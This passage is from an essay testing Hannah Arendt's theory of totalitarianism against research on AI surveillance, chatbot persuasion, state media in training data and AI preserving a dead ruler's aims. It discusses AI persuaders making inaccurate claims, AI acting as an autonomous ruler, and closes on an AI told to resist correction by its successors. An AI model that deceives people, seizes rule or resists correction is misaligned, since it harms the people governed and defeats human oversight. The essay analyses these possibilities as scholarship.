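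All this makes Arendt a poor guide to most present-day autocrats, but it doesn't make lasting rule less likely. Several of her reasons for expecting collapse concern the damage terror does to a regime, such as lost skills and panic among officials. A ruler who stays in power by steering what people see and do avoids this damage, and AI could make the steering cheaper and tailor it to each person. On this view, the better AI substitutes for terror, the less Arendt's argument applies and the longer the regime may last.

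But spin has its own weaknesses. A ruler who claims to be competent has more to fear from a recession than one who claims to carry out the law of history. He also has to stop the people who see through him from convincing everyone else. If he resorts to mass terror to do it, he faces its drawbacks again.

### Who joined the Nazi Party

Arendt's history is open to challenge as well as her definition. She thought that totalitarian movements recruited isolated people whose class and party ties had dissolved. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, tested this kind of theory on interwar Germany and name Arendt among its proponents. They used surviving city directories from the 1920s to count 22,127 associations in 229 towns and cities, leaving out political and religious groups. Sports clubs, choirs, animal breeders and gymnasts made up more than 45% of the total. They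 then matched the towns to 9,169 people who joined the Nazi Party between 1925 and January 1933, drawn from a random sample of membership cards.

The party grew faster in towns with more clubs per inhabitant. In towns with above-median club density, about 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined, compared with 28 in the rest, a difference of 27%. After controlling for population and for the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers, the researchers found that people joined at least 15% faster for each one-standard-deviation increase in club density. The pattern held for civic clubs, such as chess and hiking clubs, as well as for military ones.

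Towns with many clubs might have differed in some other way that favored the Nazis, so Satyanath and colleagues looked at where the clubs came from. Club density in the 1920s followed a pattern already visible in the 1860s, which partly reflected how local officials had lifted restrictions around the revolution of 1848. Towns that sent delegates to the revolution's left-wing Democratic Congresses also had more clubs in the 1920s, so the clubs are unlikely to be a sign of earlier sympathy for Nazi ideas. The researchers again found a strong link with Nazi Party entry when they used the 1860s figures to predict later club density. In their most conservative test, which compares towns only within the same German state, the effect of overall club density falls by about half and is only marginally significant.

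Comparing towns can't show whether the joiners themselves were sociable, but earlier research on individuals suggests they were. In the university town of Marburg, the historian Rudy Koshar found that new Nazi members belonged to more clubs on average than people who did not join the party. One of them, a salesman named Emil Wissner, was active in two gymnastics clubs and used his position to win over many others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Nazism was a movement of lonely people.

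The evidence on clubs counts less against Arendt's claim that the party system had broken down. A man could belong to a rabbit-breeding club and still feel that no party represented him. Satyanath and colleagues also found no link between club density and Nazi Party entry in German states with more stable governments. Social ties seem to have led people to join mainly where politics was already failing, which fits at least part of her account.

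The entry figures stop in January 1933, so they don't show what a regime does to social ties once it is in power. One bank clerk called the Wandervogel, a youth movement devoted to hiking and music, his "personal preparatory school for National Socialism", but the Nazis outlawed it after 1933. A movement can evidently grow through people's friendships and then attack the organizations that fostered them. But rulers don't always need to break such ties. Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson, whose work Satyanath and colleagues cite, found that powerful chiefs in Sierra Leone build up social ties to control and monitor people.

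The study weakens the argument that chatbots and feeds will make people lonely and so produce recruits for totalitarian movements, but it doesn't affect the argument that an AI-backed government could keep people apart once it was in power.

Canovan also argues that Arendt's tracing of totalitarian methods to European imperialism works much better for the Nazis than for Stalin, whose rule owed more to Russian political traditions, Leninism and the civil war. Arendt's picture of a regime in destructive motion has held up better. The historian Hans Mommsen, whom Canovan quotes, likewise found that Nazi politics could not create lasting political structures. So for Nazism at least, Arendt's account of why the regime could not become stable has stronger support than her account of who joined the movement.

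### The unprecedented and its precedents

Arendt warned against the kind of comparison that many writers on AI now make with her work. In the 1950 preface to *Origins*, she wrote that comprehension does not mean "deducing the unprecedented from precedents" or using analogies that dull the shock of what has happened. She repeated the warning almost word for word in her preface to Part One, where she also objected to equating totalitarianism with its elements, such as racism. She wrote that it would be a serious error to underestimate racism's role in governing the American South, but an even more serious one to conclude that large parts of the United States had been under totalitarian rule for over a century. By the same reasoning, mass surveillance and AI propaganda do not by themselves make a country totalitarian.

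Her warning does not rule out comparison. She spent a third of the book looking for precedents in imperialism, which she thought made totalitarianism easier to understand without having caused it. But she also wrote in *Ideology and Terror* that the true predicaments of the time might take their authentic form, "though not necessarily the cruelest", only once totalitarianism was past. On that view, the most important features of AI-backed rule may have no counterpart in her book.

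The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI is this kind of novelty. In a London conversation on October 5, 2026, published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that fascism isn't the worst-case scenario, because "Fascism is still human." He mainly argues that AIs are agents, not tools. People decide whether nuclear energy lights a city or destroys it, but an AI can make decisions by itself. He added that he knows of no case in which a less intelligent entity controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens do not control humans. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because chickens didn't design humans, while developers have at least some influence over their systems' goals.

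If AI did rule, much of Arendt's analysis would not apply. There would be no leader to die, no frightened entourage and no executioners who needed an ideology to prepare them. Her ideas about loneliness and birth could still apply to the people under such rule. In one respect, an AI ruler would fit her theory better than Hitler or Stalin did. Totalitarian leaders claimed merely to carry out a law of nature or history that nobody could change, and a machine with fixed goals might actually behave that way.

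Günther Anders, a philosopher and Arendt's first husband, went further and regarded technology itself as totalitarian. In Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* (2026), Elke Schwarz explains that Anders thought people had come to measure themselves by the perfection of their machines and to feel ashamed of having been born instead of made, which he called "Promethean shame". People then adapt to what the machines can do, which limits how they act and what alternatives they can imagine. They also hand responsibility for moral decisions to computers and disown the results.

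Anders describes something real about officials who leave decisions to software, and it can happen without a dictator. But if technology itself is totalitarian, the word applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, and no longer distinguishes a government that merely uses AI from one that uses it to dominate everyone. This would also change what it means for totalitarian rule to last, since the condition Anders describes could continue through any number of elections and revolutions.

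## What the evidence says about surveillance, propaganda and succession

Researchers have begun to test several of the practical claims on both sides, using evidence mainly from present-day China, East Germany and experiments with British volunteers. None of these settings is totalitarian in Arendt's sense, so the results bear more on particular limits to totalitarian rule, such as the need for informers, than on her theory as a whole.

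### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether AI helps an autocracy keep order. It matches news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with facial-recognition contracts in a database of about three million government purchases. Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest.

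The researchers used weather to test whether facial recognition helped police prevent unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, which makes a simple comparison between places misleading. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local weather affects whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. This effect was weaker where the police already owned more facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the effect by about a quarter, and the combination of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't just a sign of well-run local government.

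The estimate is imprecise and, in the baseline version, significant only at the 10% level. Three quarters of the recorded events were demands or threats, not protests. The study therefore shows that police with AI can reduce local incidents, but not that they can stop a movement that could bring down a government. Beraja and colleagues do not think China yet owes its stability mainly to AI.

They also found that the purchases helped the industry. Firms that won their first police contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. This is evidence against the idea that repression always reduces a regime's technical skill, as Stalin's purges did. But it covers only one industry, which was free to sell at home and abroad.

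The data end in 2020. Two years later, protests against the COVID lockdowns surprised the Chinese government. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei gives several reasons, including two problems that more cameras would not have fixed. The protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing.

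### The people behind the cameras

Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. AI seems to have replaced some patrols while creating work for people who could interpret its output.

Pei's book *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that Chinese surveillance still depends on labor and organization. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that he used local government yearbooks to estimate that 9.8 to 15.4 million people, or 0.7–1.1% of the population, are informants of the most general kind. Most are unpaid. The party can recruit them because it has cells throughout society and influence over people's careers, and their help lets it keep its secret police fairly small. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, China would need about 8.5 million secret police, but it has only about 2 million uniformed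 police. Pei thinks other autocracies can import the cameras but can't reproduce the party's organization, so they will get much less control from the same equipment.

The labor required also limits how many people the state can watch closely. Two mass programs list 7.3–12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to a single target. At that rate, ten million targets would require 50 million watchers. Pei expects that the system could be overwhelmed if economic stagnation drove another 1% of the population into protest or other antigovernment activity. He also told Cheung that the system is for monitoring known threats and can't be used to predict new ones.

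Newer AI could matter most in reading what people write to each other. Pei points out that people can defeat surveillance technology by wearing a mask or wrapping a phone in foil, but neither hides their messages. A language model that read everyone's messages could monitor all the people on a watchlist at once and search the other 99% of the population for people to add. Pei's evidence is about a system built mostly before such models existed, and he says outsiders know little about how its high-tech part works. So he has shown that China has needed informants up to now, but not that every later regime will.

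In the 1980s about 1% of East Germans secretly reported to the Stasi, the state security service. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighboring counties on opposite sides of district borders to test Arendt's idea that such surveillance spreads suspicion. Each Stasi district office ran surveillance in its own way, but the districts could not make laws, so the paired counties had different numbers of informers but differed little in other ways.

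A study of Stasi informers in East Germany assigned people to the county where they lived before the Berlin Wall fell and looked at their later survey answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in a county's informer density, more than a third of the average, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations in surveys from 2003 and 2008. It also lowered monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The effect on trust is small, but it lasted more than a decade after the Stasi had gone.

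That supports Arendt's account of atomization, but it doesn't show that atomization keeps a regime in power. Dissent revived in East Germany in the late 1970s and grew through the 1980s despite the informers, and the state collapsed.

Stasi informers damaged trust because they were colleagues, neighbors and friends, so AI surveillance would not necessarily have the same effect. A state that learned the same things from software might leave friendships more or less intact, and so know more about its subjects while atomizing them less. But people might also stop speaking openly to anyone who carries a phone. The East German results are consistent with either possibility.

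Officials may stay in the system without restraining it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six policing, surveillance and military systems, including license-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, Israel's Lavender, Russia's Sfera and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It finds features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, such as police use of administrative data and users who ignored procedures meant to keep a human in control. The study relies on public documents and doesn't measure whether any system prevented resistance. But it matters for the argument about robot soldiers, which assumes that human enforcers are a check because they can refuse. An official who approves whatever the software proposes is a weak check, although he could still start refusing in a crisis.

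### Opinions that change and fade

Chatbots can change political opinions, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on a 100-point scale.

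Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points, and never more than one. This weakens the idea that a state chatbot would be powerful because it could fit its explanation to each listener. The number of checkable claims the model made mattered much more. The most persuasive setups were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the source of its influence.

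Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against elite debaters and professional canvassers. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a person, they only tied with debaters who had trained against them.

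In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation therefore had little lasting effect. A ruler's chatbot could repeat its message every day for years, which the experiments didn't test. The participants were also paid volunteers, who talked to the AI for a median of 14 minutes. People who are bored by politics may not talk to it for that long.

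Participants' sense that the AI had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This result closely resembles Arendt's description of the ideal subject, who can no longer tell fact from fiction, but she meant a lasting loss of judgment among lonely people. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and hardly anyone could have checked them in that time, so being fooled was ordinary ignorance. Participants also went back to their friends and newspapers afterwards. The experiments measured agreement with a policy and didn't test whether people became worse at judging later claims.

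If anything, the success of fact-heavy arguments suggests that people still want reasons for what they believe, since someone who had stopped caring about the truth would not be persuaded by 37 claims. A propagandist can exploit that desire for reasons.

Early attempts to use chatbots for covert propaganda had little success. In 2024 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence operations, most of which had attracted little engagement. But OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches, and a government's propaganda at home may face less competition from other news than a foreign campaign does.

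### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots it doesn't own, because language models learn from the web and governments publish a lot of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies showing that government control of the media already affects what models say. In two of them, commercial models gave more positive answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English.

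The audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later tested newer models and found that they complete memorized phrases from state-coordinated media at substantially higher rates. This doesn't prove that the newer models are more biased, since a model can memorize a slogan without endorsing it in its answers.

The amount of this material depends heavily on the language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in web text used to train models. They separated outlets whose content the government controls from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise came mostly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages,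 so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%.

State media supply a far larger share of web pages in smaller languages: 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. More than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages come from controlled outlets, which here also include American-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia. Li and colleagues also had models look up articles before answering questions about territorial disputes. The models' answers shifted toward the claims of the country whose state media they retrieved.

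Chatbots that cite sources show a similar pattern. According to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), when users asked in their own country's language, 16.7% of citations to that country's media went to state-controlled outlets, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Relative to their web traffic, state-controlled outlets were cited 1.65 times as often as comparable commercial ones. This gap arose because commercial outlets received only 61% of the citations expected from their traffic, while state-controlled outlets received almost exactly the expected number.

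These studies suggest that foreign chatbots may not always give people the outside facts that Arendt thought dangerous to totalitarian rule, because people who ask in the language of a controlled press get answers closer to what that press prints. This protects a regime only partly, since they can often get a different answer by asking in English. Slanted answers and changed opinions also fall far short of the loss of judgment Arendt described.

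### What reaches the ruler

The same slant could mislead the ruler. But Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that twentieth-century dictatorships suffered because nobody could process all the information gathered at the center, and that AI might make centralization an advantage. If so, a future ruler would make fewer of the mistakes that weakened earlier regimes.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace replied to this kind of argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). A machine-learning system improves when people notice and correct its errors. Elections, courts and a free press help democracies do this, however badly. In an autocracy, officials hide failures and citizens hide their opinions, so the system learns from distorted data and the ruler receives the distortions as objective findings. He acts on them, and his subjects respond with more of the behavior he wants to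 see.

Eddie Yang, who also worked on the state media study, tested part of this in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. He found that an AI censor was less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand, because people had already learned to write cautiously. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people started to say what they really thought. More data did not easily solve the problem, though text from freer countries helped.

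Current language models are trained on plenty of such text, so they may suffer less from this than the systems Yang studied. But a regime that controlled the whole world would eventually run out of such text. Yang's result suggests that world rule, which Arendt and Caplan both thought would make totalitarianism more secure, would also make the regime's AI systems less accurate at assessing its subjects.

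Fear hides what people think more than what they do. People watch their words, but they still have to travel, buy food and go to work, and a government can learn a good deal about shortages or absenteeism from records of these activities. It can also learn from informants. Pei told Cheung that only about 3% of what general informants report concerns dissidents and banned groups, while the rest describes what is happening in society. Beraja and colleagues mention the view that Beijing benefits from press reports of local unrest because they reveal what local officials would rather hide. AI could combine all this information much faster, but it would still have trouble predicting who will stay loyal to the ruler once disobedience looks safe.

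Pei said in China Leadership Monitor that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping. Because Xi is staying in office for more than ten years, he must also promote younger people he barely knows. This is close to Caplan's problem of the closet sceptic. Such officials know they are being watched and have every reason to produce reassuring data, so surveillance probably helps least with them.

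### Keeping a dead ruler's aims

An AI that carried out a ruler's wishes after his death would avoid the problem of choosing a successor, but only if developers could reliably give it those wishes, which nobody yet knows how to do. This would be especially hard for a ruler because he could compare the system's decisions with his own and correct them only while he lived, but would need it most in situations that arose after his death.

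The persuasion and state media studies suggest that present models can't yet reliably preserve an institution's aims. A model whose view of China's leaders depends on the language of the question has no settled view to preserve. Retraining can also change a model in ways its makers may not want. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o and found the later one 3.5 points more persuasive, while the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. An institution that kept updating its AI to deal with new technology would risk changing the system's aims. Without updates, the aims might stay the same while the system became less competent than its rivals.

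The failures of current systems don't show that later ones will fail too, and Finnveden and colleagues are writing about systems built after someone has solved alignment. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make AI follow instructions reliably, and a method that worked for an honest company would probably work for a dictator too. The dictator also might not need a perfect copy of his judgment. A system that only had to keep his party in office and suppress its rivals would have a much narrower job than one that had to decide every question as he would.

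Giving a system its aims is also a separate problem from preserving them. A stored model doesn't change by itself, so if training distorted what the ruler wanted, the institution could preserve the distortion as well as it would have preserved his actual aims. His successors might discover the mistake and be unable to correct it, because he had told the system to resist correction.
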